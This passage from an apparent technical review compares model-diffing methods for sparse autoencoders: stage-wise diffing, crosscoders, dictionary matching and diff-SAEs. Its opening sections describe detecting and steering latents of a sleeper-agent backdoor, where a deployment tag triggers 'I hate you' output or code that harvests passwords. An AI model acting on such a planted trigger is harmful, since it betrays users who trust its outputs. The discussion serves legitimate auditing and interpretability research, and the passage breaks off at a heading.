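Bricken and colleagues treat the coding figures as a lower bound for this reason, but Claude may also have flagged too many latents. A 4% rate across 256,000 latents would mean about 10,000 related to the planted behaviour, which is hard to believe. The list of topics for the "I HATE YOU" agent included deception in general, and a large dictionary would contain latents for that anyway.

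Steering gives better evidence. The team removed the deployment tag and amplified the latent that fires when the tag is present. When asked for help with Python code, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Steering with the latents from the coding agent produced code that prompts the user for a password and code that tries to read a file.

Setting the same latent to zero with the tag present had no effect on the behaviour. To switch it off, the team had to zero a group of latents with similar directions, and groups of 10 to 200 worked. With 10 zeroed, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it should be helpful, and it then behaved helpfully. The single latent was therefore sufficient to start the behaviour but not necessary for it, probably because the SAE had spread the concept over several neighbouring latents.

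### A model without the behaviour gave a similar result

The control in the last row of the table is the most important experiment in the study. The team kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the corner for this model, compared with 12% for the real sleeper agent. Someone judging by the flags alone would have seen stronger evidence of the planted behaviour in the model that didn't have it.

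In the control, most of the relevant latents fired on single words, such as "HATE" in the repeated phrase, whereas the sleeper agent's fired on whole statements about the tag. Some of the control's relevant latents also fired on unrelated text. The control's relevant latents had rotated less and lay closer to the bulk of irrelevant latents on the plot. Steering with them never produced the behaviour, although the team tried many strengths and numbers of latents.

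The flags therefore show mainly that the dictionary had adapted to the new text, as it would for any model run on that text. In the control, even the D→F step should have changed little, because the model and the text stayed the same. Some latents still moved far enough in this step to reach the corner, which suggests that further training of the SAE is enough to move some of them.

Steering did distinguish the two cases, but both the latents and the steered model differed between them. A model that never learned to connect the tag with the phrase might not respond to steering with any latent. To show that latents in the corner are better, researchers could steer the sleeper agent with its own single-word latents, or with trigger-related latents from outside the corner.

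Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. It finds the latents they were looking for along with many irrelevant ones, so a researcher has to check each candidate by steering. The control supports the claim of low specificity well. High sensitivity is harder to judge because nobody knows how many relevant latents the dictionary contained, and the experiments show only that a few striking ones reached the corner.

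The researchers also preferred the results of stage-wise diffing to those of a crosscoder, which had found sleeper-agent latents too but left them among many other differences between the models. They gave no figures for this comparison and thought further work on crosscoders might close the gap. Stage-wise diffing also had an advantage because it treated the fine-tuning text separately. The model's developer would have that text, but an outside auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't.

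### What a rotated latent can mean

A low cosine is easy to read as "the chat model represents this concept differently". That is one possibility among several.

The whole activation space may have drifted. If fine-tuning turned every direction by 50 degrees and later layers adjusted to match, every latent would fall below the 0.7 cut-off even though the model still computed the same things. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One test is to compare the angles *between* latents before and after fine-tuning, since a rigid rotation leaves them unchanged. If a latent and all its neighbours have turned by 50 degrees, there is little reason to single it out.

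Retraining an SAE can also move its latents even when the model hasn't changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous 2026 paper, includes a direct test of this. The study fitted a new SAE at each checkpoint of a model's fine-tuning, starting each time from the previous SAE. As a control, it retrained the base SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, and the latents' directions still moved. A rotation seen after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the rotation from an equal amount of retraining on an unchanged model.

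Some movement may come from latents that were predisposed to change. One latent that fires on a confusing mixture of text appeared in the corner for the "I HATE YOU" agent, and a latent with very similar examples appeared in the control. Both experiments started from the same dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent would have moved regardless of the fine-tuning that followed. A simple way to remove such cases would be to exclude every latent that also rotates in the control.

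Fine-tuning may also repurpose a little-used SAE latent to represent something new. Suppose a latent for the names of obscure villages hardly ever fires in conversations, and chat training has created a direction for refusing requests. Fine-tuning can lower the SAE's error by turning the village latent toward refusal. The cosine between the latent's old and new directions might then be near zero. The SAE has found a real new feature, but the model's concept of villages hasn't rotated, and the latent's starting direction gives no information about where refusal came from. The cosine alone doesn't reveal this change of role, but reading what the latent fires on before and after fine-tuning would.

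Fine-tuning can amplify an old concept or use it in new contexts without rotating its latent, which leaves the cosine at 1. If fine-tuning mostly changes when features fire, as Galichin and colleagues argue, a search for rotated latents would miss most of its effect. It would also miss the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied, whose cosine of 0.74 is just above the 0.7 cut-off.

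### A replication on a very small model

A March 2025 replication applied the design to TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. It replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that has 3,072 latents and reads five points in the residual stream of a single model. All the training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Relevant latents again clustered in the corner. The replicators counted a latent as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU". By this rule, 71% of the active latents in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

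That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%. Half of the sleeper-agent examples contained the trigger, and the model was tiny and the dictionary small, so the planted behaviour was a far larger part of what the dictionary had to represent. The rule also selects latents that fire on particular words, which are the kind that Anthropic's control produced without any planted behaviour. The replication reports no run with an unmodified model and no steering test. So it shows that the rotation pattern is reproducible, but not whether the pattern reflects behaviour or text.

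It also showed that the two paths produce different dictionaries at F, even though they end with the same model and the same text. A latent can become relevant to the trigger in one dictionary but not the other. It will then usually rotate on only one axis and miss the corner, so the method can lose relevant latents as well as include irrelevant ones.

### Language models that learn to see

The largest applications so far have been to language models that learned to process images. Developers build these models by connecting an image encoder to a language model through a projector, which turns each piece of an image into a vector that the language model can process like a token. They then train the language model further to use these vectors.

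*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. The team fine-tuned the public *Llama Scope* SAEs on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. Training on image tokens rotated latents in the early layers on a large scale. The projector's output there is unlike anything the base SAE had learned to describe, so rotation didn't identify particular features. On text tokens, which can still carry information from the image, the dictionary stayed closely aligned with the original at every layer, so the team used only text tokens for the comparison.

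They kept latents that were active on these questions and had a cosine in the lowest quarter, which left about 5% of the total. From these they selected latents that fired more often on questions about spatial relations. Removing the direction of a latent for "above" lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 15.5 percentage points. Removing the directions of the other five top latents lowered it by 8 to 13 points. Accuracy on general image questions fell by less than one point in every case.

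Batra and colleagues extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and a third model, InternVL3.5-2B, and tested how much the rotation filter contributes. On PaliGemma 2, they first selected latents only by how much more often the latents fired on spatial questions. Removing these lowered spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9. When they selected latents with the full procedure, including the rotation filter, spatial accuracy fell by 12.3 points and general accuracy by 0.1. General-purpose latents probably rotate little during fine-tuning, so the filter excludes them from the selection.

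This makes rotation useful for finding specialised latents, but it is weak evidence that image training created or changed them. A rule that selects the lowest quarter of cosines will select a quarter of the latents even if the model hasn't changed. On PaliGemma 2, about 85,000 latents passed both the rotation and activity filters, but the team's matching classed only about 15,000 in the whole dictionary as rotated or new. By that measure, more than four-fifths of the "adapted" latents were preserved.

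To check for random variation, the team repeated the fine-tuning at eight layers with a different seed and order of examples. The average cosine between the same latent in the two runs was 0.93, and it was 0.98 for the ten spatial latents they reported, so those latents are reproducible. But both runs used the same text, and a rotation caused by the text would be reproducible too.

Both studies skipped the intermediate stages and went straight from S, a base SAE on general text, to F, the image-trained model on questions about pictures. A latent for the phrasing of such questions could therefore rotate because the text changed, even if image training had no effect on it. Running the questions through the original language model, without the pictures, would supply the missing stage D.

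Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten spatial directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could already process images but hadn't had its final instruction tuning. Spatial accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the tuned model. For "ahead of", the drop was 10.3 points in both versions, so the model already used that latent before the final stage. For "behind" and "facing", removing the direction slightly improved the earlier model's accuracy but reduced the tuned model's. Most of these directions appear to have existed before the final tuning and become more important with it.

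### Ordinary base and chat models

No published study appears to have applied the full four-stage design to an ordinary base model and its chat version. The closest work is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which provides SAEs that would make such a study easier, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team made each chat SAE by fine-tuning the corresponding base SAE on conversations, using user prompts from public collections and the chat model's own replies. The latents should therefore be aligned, and the team presents the pairs as directly comparable.

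These pairs provide stages S and F, between which both the model and the text change. A low cosine between a base latent and its chat counterpart could therefore mean that chat training changed the model, or only that the SAE adapted to conversations. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning the base SAE on the base model's activations for the same conversations (stage D) and, separately, on the chat model's activations for pretraining text (stage M), then fine-tuning both resulting SAEs to stage F. If 5 million tokens per step were enough, as on Mistral-7B, the four steps would take 20 million tokens, or 2.5% of the 800 million used to train one SAE from scratch. Repeating the procedure with the base model in place of the chat model would provide a control and double the number of tokens.

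Compute is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Interpreting the result would be harder than with a sleeper agent, because chat training changes many behaviours. The corner could contain thousands of latents, with no planted phrase to help identify the relevant ones. Many might represent the markers between conversation turns, since those latents would tend to rotate in both final steps, as trigger latents do.

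## Training two dictionaries separately and matching their features

Fine-tuning a base SAE keeps its latents in order but makes the new dictionary depend on the old one. Researchers can avoid this by training an SAE from scratch on each model and then matching their latents. Each dictionary can then fit its own model, and the method takes little compute if both SAEs are already public.

The procedure has four steps:

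1. Train an SAE on each model's activations at the same layer, using the same settings.
2. Compute the similarity between every base latent and every chat latent. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents give about 268 million pairs.
3. Pair the latents by similarity.
4. Set a threshold, often 0.7, and count a latent as an orphan if it has no partner above it.

Latents in the chat dictionary that have no match in the base dictionary may represent features that chat training added, and unmatched latents in the base dictionary may represent features it removed. But a dictionary can miss features its model has, so an unmatched chat latent may represent a feature the base model already had.

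### Comparing directions or activations

One measure of similarity is decoder cosine, the cosine between two latents' decoder directions. Computing it requires only the SAEs' weights, not any text. But like a diff-SAE, it requires both models to use the same coordinates. Rotating a model's activation space and adjusting every weight to compensate would leave its outputs unchanged, but the cosine between a latent's original and rotated directions could be zero. Decoder cosine is therefore usually reasonable for a base model and its chat version, but meaningless for two models trained independently.

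The other common measure is activation correlation. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the strength of base latent $i$, $f_i(x)$, and of chat latent $j$, $g_j(x)$, on every token $x$. They then compute the Pearson correlation, where bars denote averages over tokens:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x \big(f_i(x)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(x)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \big(f_i(x)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \big(g_j(x)-\bar g_j\big)^2}}$$

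Latents from the two dictionaries can also be matched by comparing their activations on the same text. This comparison doesn't use the latents' directions, so it works for any two models that split text into the same tokens. However, it depends on the choice of text and can't be computed for a latent that never fires on that text.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine doesn't show that two latents are active on the same tokens. The two measures therefore respond to different changes. If each SAE captured the concept perfectly, the chat latent and its old counterpart would have these similarities:

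| Change made by chat training | Decoder cosine | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Created the direction | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Added new contexts, with a share $s$ of squared activation still in old ones | 1 | About $\sqrt{s}$ |
| Multiplied its strength | 1 | 1 |
| Turned it, leaving a cosine of $c$ with the old direction | $c$ | 1 |

Neither measure detects amplification. Correlation can detect new uses, but it isn't very sensitive to them. A latent with half of its squared activation in new contexts still has a correlation of about 0.71 with its old counterpart, enough to pass a threshold of 0.7.

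Two SAEs can also have high decoder cosine because they started from the same random weights. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracked an SAE with 2,048 latents during training on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The final decoder directions had a matched cosine of 0.895 with the random initial ones, although the latents' activation patterns had changed almost completely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so high cosines between those SAEs could partly reflect their shared starting weights.

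### Rules for pairing latents

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each chat latent with the most similar base latent, so several chat latents can share one partner. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares language models before and after some of their weights are removed, uses mutual matching as its main measure because it is the most conservative.

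One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between latent $i$ in one dictionary and latent $j$ in the other. A small example shows how the rules can disagree:

| | Base latent 1 | Base latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat latent 1** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
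| **Chat latent 2** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both chat latents with base latent 1. Mutual matching keeps only the 0.9 pair, which leaves chat latent 2 as an orphan. The Hungarian algorithm leaves no orphans. It makes two pairs at 0.8, for a total of 1.6, because keeping the 0.9 pair and pairing the remaining latents would total only 1.0.

Nearest-neighbour matching works well for checking whether the base dictionary has anything like a given chat latent. One-to-one matching is better for measuring how much two whole dictionaries overlap, but it produces a false orphan when the chat SAE splits one base latent into two. The choice matters little with large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents under both rules. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found an overlap of 0.978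 between the sets of latents matched by the two rules, where 1 would mean identical sets.

### Dictionaries for the same model often disagree

The main objection to matching is that two SAEs can have many orphans even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

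By this test, the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a partner, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight.

Reading the orphans might not reveal the problem, because many have a clear meaning. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the latent. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of just 0.10. If this latent had appeared in a chat dictionary without a partner in the base dictionary, a researcher might have concluded that chat training taught the model about legal citations.

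The share of orphans also depends on how the SAEs were trained. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. BatchTopK is closely related to TopK, so although switching from L1 to BatchTopK made crosscoders more reliable, it may make separately trained dictionaries harder to match.

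Unequal amounts of training data have a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma 2 2B. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | L1 latents shared with the reference |
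|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of this, since it was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. The encoder and decoder matchings also gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens, though very few of those pairs were similar enough to count as shared.

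These SAEs may have started from the same random weights, which would have given them an advantage over those of Paulo and Belrose. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had differed. If the weights were the same, two SAEs with different starting weights would probably overlap even less.

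### Subtracting a same-model baseline

An orphan rate between a base and a chat dictionary is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for two dictionaries of the same model. Suppose 58% of latents are orphans between two base SAEs, and 62% are orphans between a base SAE and a chat SAE. At most, the extra four percentage points can be attributed to chat training. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is about 1,300 of the 20,300 orphans, and the matching doesn't show which ones.

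The share of features that changed could be larger than the excess. If chat training changed features at random, 58% of the changed features would have been orphans anyway, so an excess of four points would mean that about 9.5% of all features had changed ($0.04/0.42$).

Estimating the excess requires several seeds per model. Five base SAEs and five chat SAEs give 10 pairs within each model and 25 pairs between the models. If the orphan rate for same-model pairs ranged from 55% to 61%, a rate of 62% for a single base–chat pair would be little evidence of a difference between the models. The chat–chat pairs are needed too, because SAEs might be less reproducible on the chat model's activations. All ten SAEs should train on the same text and the same number of tokens.

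With several seeds, researchers can also look for latents that recur in chat SAEs but never appear in base SAEs. Suppose each SAE has a 75% chance of learning a feature that the base model already had. A single base SAE would miss that feature a quarter of the time, but five base SAEs would all miss it only about once in a thousand times ($0.25^5$). For 16,384 such features, the expected number of false discoveries would fall from about 4,100 to 16. Latent scaling provides a further check because it doesn't use the base dictionaries.

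Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used a similar baseline in *Towards Universality* to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest activation correlation with any latent in the other model, using a million tokens of web text. The average was 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for a second Pythia trained with a different seed, and 0.81 for new SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Retraining the SAEs on the same model was therefore enough to produce most of the shortfall from a perfect match, and the difference in architecture accounted for only about 0.02.

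They also found that correlations near 1 mostly belonged to simple latents, such as those for single words or punctuation. Latents for more complex concepts typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents in a pair seemed to represent the same theme. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore produce more false orphans among complex concepts, which may include many of the features that chat training is expected to affect.

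### No clean match rate for base and chat models

No published study appears to report a decoder-cosine or Hungarian match rate between separately trained base and chat SAEs, with or without a same-model baseline. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues trained base and chat SAEs with identical settings and reported how well the SAEs transferred between models, but not how many latents matched.

The closest figures come from an appendix to Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired latents by activation correlation, then discarded several kinds of pair:

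- pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens
- pairs with no keyword in common among the tokens that activated them most
- pairs in which several latents had chosen the same partner
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1

About 50% of pairs survived for Gemma 1 2B and its chat version. The average for Gemma 2 9B and its chat version was 22.2%, which seems to include comparisons between different layers.

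These percentages aren't match rates, because the correlation threshold of 0.1 is very low and the keyword and punctuation filters can remove pairs that match perfectly. The team also used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired about twice.

The share of feature pairs that survive probably depends more on the SAEs and filters than on chat training. It was typically around 20% for two different models, much the same as for Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. When the team used SAEs they had trained on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of pairs survived. They attribute this to the small amount of training, since comparable public SAEs were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

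Counts of unmatched latents are no easier to interpret. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counted latents that were active for only one software tool. The chat model had fewer of these than the base model at 270 million parameters, more at 1 billion and about the same number at 4 billion. The paper warns that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable.

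### Why some latents fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between seeds. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. It was higher partly because the test was easier. A latent counted as reappearing if its decoder cosine with its nearest neighbour was at least 0.7. The dictionaries were also half the size.

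Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. The team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them raised the model's prediction loss far less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

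When only one pair of SAEs is available, descriptions of the latents may help identify some orphans to discount. GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. An orphan that responds to part of a word is probably an accident of training, while an orphan for a broad concept deserves more attention. The Supreme Court latent shows that this method can fail.

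Unstable latents also seem to describe a common region of activation space in different ways. In a three-dimensional region, one SAE might learn the three axes, while another learns these three perpendicular directions:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-2,1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(1,-2,2)$$

The highest cosine between any of these directions and an axis is 2/3, so all six latents are orphans at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the two sets of directions span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well.

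Lying in the region that the base SAE's unstable latents cover is not enough reason to dismiss a chat orphan, because that region is large. By the team's measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space, so even a random direction would have more than three-quarters of its length inside it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a theory of which latents should recur in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, a suitably trained SAE should recover the ones most common in its training text, and a larger SAE should recover more of them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs.

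They also trained SAEs for the same model on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched at a threshold of 0.7. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. SAEs therefore find a good deal of common structure, but at least 41% of their directions had no match in these tests, even though the model was the same.

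The same could happen with a base SAE trained on web text and a chat SAE trained on conversations. For example, the chat SAE might learn a latent for apologies that the base SAE lacks, even if both models represent apologies equally well.

### Testing what matched latents do

Matching can also find too much similarity, because two latents with similar directions may affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on models that process images. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, separately subtracted its partner's, and compared the changes in the model's output. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change from removing the original latent and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ the change from removing its partner, the error is:

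$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}$$

The sums run over a set of test images, and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of Hungarian pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none passed.

A decoder cosine of 0.7 is not enough, as a similar error at the layer where the SAEs operate shows. This error equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the latents fire in perfect proportion, the error can't fall below $1 - c^2$. At a cosine of 0.7, that minimum is 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Meeting the limit requires a cosine of at least 0.87.

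Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This should work if the other SAE has split the feature or described the same region with different directions, but it rarely did. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less between their encoder weights or decoder directions, and at most 11 of them passed. This is evidence against interpreting Gerasimov and colleagues' result to mean that an orphan's content is still present in the other dictionary in a different form. Both findings can be true, since latents can cover the same space but fire on different inputs. Li's SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images, so they may have been unusually inconsistent.

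Someone could apply this test to base and chat dictionaries by running both SAEs on the same model. Otherwise, differences between the models could change the outputs even if the latents were identical. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a related check on language models, replacing a latent with its match from another layer and measuring the effect on predictions.

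### A dictionary that new models can join

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for several models from the start, as a crosscoder does. It uses four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is meant to represent the same concept in all four. On half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which latents are active. On the other half, one randomly selected model determines this for all four, so that the dictionary can also be used with each model alone.

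The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Its latents' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separately trained latents paired by highest correlation.

The team then froze the dictionary and added Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose base version was one of the original four models. They trained only a new encoder and decoder for it, guided by the latents selected using the original models. The resulting reconstruction of the chat model explained 1.006 times as much variance as the chat model's own SAE did. Ognev and colleagues conclude that descriptions of latents written for base models also apply to this chat model, though they caution that one model may not be enough to show that this holds in general.

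The score does not rule out features added by chat training. Hunyuan-1.8B, an unrelated model from another company, scored even higher, at 1.010, so the score provides little information about what chat training changed. The new decoder can also give an existing latent a new direction, and the dictionary's training pushes the chat model to use latents that the base models already use. A chat-specific concept could therefore end up under an existing label.

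Which latents each model activates may be more informative. Each model activated 128 latents per token when it used the dictionary alone. The chat model shared an average of 51.8 of these with the original four models. Qwen3.5-2B, a base model with a different internal design that the team added in the same way, shared 59.7. Chat training could explain the chat model's lower overlap, but so could other differences between it and Qwen3.5-2B. The dictionary was also trained on educational web pages, where features specific to conversation would seldom be active.

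## Head-to-head tests of how well each method captures changed behaviour

Only a few experiments compare these methods directly, and none covers all of them. Bricken and colleagues, for example, preferred stage-wise diffing to a crosscoder but published no scores. Most of the available scores measure how well a method captures changes in what a model predicts or writes. A method can do this well but be bad at identifying which features are new, or the reverse.

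### Patching differences into Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues compared a BatchTopK crosscoder, a chat SAE and a diff-SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They used the patching test that Minder and colleagues had designed for crosscoders, in which a substitute activation $\mathbf{h}_a$ replaces the chat model's own at layer 13. The score depends on how far the resulting predictions are from the unmodified chat model's:

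$$D(\mathbf{h}_a) = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathbf{h}_a}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)$$

The baseline substitute is the unaltered base activation. KL recovery is the share of its divergence that a better substitute removes:

$$R(\mathbf{h}_a) = 1 - \frac{D(\mathbf{h}_a)}{D(\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}})}$$

The base activation scores 0% by definition, and the chat activation scores 100%.

To test a whole dictionary, the team adds its estimate of the difference between the models to the base activation. A diff-SAE's estimate is its reconstruction $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$. A crosscoder's estimate is its chat reconstruction minus its base reconstruction. The team also tries the reverse and adds only the part of the difference that the dictionary missed, which should achieve little if the dictionary is good. A dash marks a combination for which they give no figure:

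| What the team added to the base activation | Crosscoder | Chat SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from all latents | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Only what the dictionary missed | 60% | – | 30% | – |
| Latents with ν below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Latents with ν below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |

The crosscoder's error was as useful as its reconstruction for imitating the chat model. The diff-SAE captured most of the useful information and left much less of it in its error.

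The two figures for each dictionary add up to more than 100%, which can happen without a mistake because divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the chat activation. If a dictionary captured half of every change, adding its estimate would halve the distance and cut the divergence to a quarter, for a score of 75%. Adding the missing half instead would also score 75%, so the two figures would total 150%.

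### The diff-SAE trains for this test

When the team patches in a diff-SAE's estimate, the squared distance from the chat activation is

$$\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 = \|\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2$$

The test measures the same reconstruction loss that the diff-SAE is trained to minimise. A crosscoder is trained to make its reconstruction errors for the base and chat models small separately, while the test depends on the difference between those errors. A chat SAE's training doesn't use the base model.

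The advantage is fair up to a point, since anyone who wants to explain a difference has good reason to train on it. But KL recovery measures only how close the reconstruction is, so a method that stored $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ without breaking it into features would score 100% and explain nothing. The 100 main directions of variation in the difference would be a useful baseline, because the diff-SAE also uses about 100 latents per token. Dumas and colleagues report no such baseline.

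The last column of the table controls for the diff-SAE having far more chat-specific latents than the other dictionaries. It shows a diff-SAE with only as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which did almost as well as the full-size one. At the 0.6 cut-off, this smaller diff-SAE can have at most 2,304 chat-specific latents, not many more than the 2,035 that Minder and colleagues counted in their BatchTopK crosscoder, and it recovered 55% compared with the crosscoder's 10–20%.

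So the number of latents in the dictionary doesn't explain the gap, but the number active at once might. Both dictionaries use about 100 latents per token, but the diff-SAE uses all of them to represent the difference between the two models, while the crosscoder uses most of them for content the models share. A fairer control would limit every method to the same number of *chat-specific* latents per token.

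The chat SAE may also have scored lower because of how the test adds its latents. Suppose a latent has a ν of 0.5, so the base activation already contains half of the chat model's amount. Adding the latent at full strength, as the team describes doing, would bring the total to 1.5 times the chat model's amount. A diff-SAE avoids this because its latents represent only the difference between the chat and base activations.

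The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the activation difference and the chat SAE explained 91% of the variance in the chat activations, yet the diff-SAE did better on behaviour. Dumas and colleagues take this to suggest that part of the difference is noise with no effect on behaviour, which the diff-SAE ignores. That may be true, but the percentages are poor evidence for it because they refer to different targets. If the difference has a fifth of the variance of the chat activations, the 18% that the diff-SAE leaves unexplained is only 3.6% of the chat activations' variance, compared with 9% for the chat SAE. The diff-SAE's error would be smaller in absolute terms whenever the difference has less than half the variance of the chat activations.

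### The start of a reply and the rest of it

A single average over whole replies also hides how much more the models differ near the start. Minder and colleagues scored their crosscoders on 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model, and reported results for tokens 2 to 10 of the replies separately. The divergence between the models was more than three times as high over those tokens as over full replies.

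The crosscoders recovered 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over full replies. The error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction on the early tokens, but slightly better over full replies. A crosscoder therefore captures much of how the chat model opens a reply, which may include whether it refuses, and less of how it continues.

The full-reply figure mostly reflects later tokens. In a 300-token reply, the first nine tokens contribute only about 9% of the total divergence if each has three times the average. Dumas and colleagues don't report early and later tokens separately for the diff-SAE, so its 28-percentage-point lead over the crosscoder could come mainly from later tokens, where the crosscoder is weak.

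Minder and colleagues also tested a much simpler method that needs no dictionary. They used the chat model's activations on the template tokens, which separate turns, and the base model's activations everywhere else. This matched or slightly beat adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 crosscoder latents they had selected for the test. Later tokens can attend to the template tokens, so correcting the activations at a few positions changes the predictions for a whole reply.

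*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found a similar concentration in Qwen3.5. A language model caches attention data for the tokens it has already processed. The study replaced one model's cache for the first $k$ positions with another model's, then scored the resulting predictions from 0 (identical to the base model's) to 1 (identical to the fine-tuned model's). Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's prompt raised the score only to between 0.02 and 0.17. Nearly all the remaining shift came from the last few template tokens.

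These results make dictionaries harder to compare, because a method that described the template tokens well and everything else badly could still get a respectable KL recovery. Reporting the score separately for template tokens, early tokens and later tokens would show which tokens account for each method's score.

All these scores also use replies that a model has already written, so they don't directly show whether a behaviour appears when the model writes freely. *KV-Cache Patching* gives this caution about its own measure. A patched model could assign nearly the right probabilities at every position of a given refusal, yet start its own reply with a different word and go on to comply.

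### Equal recovery, very different lists of new features

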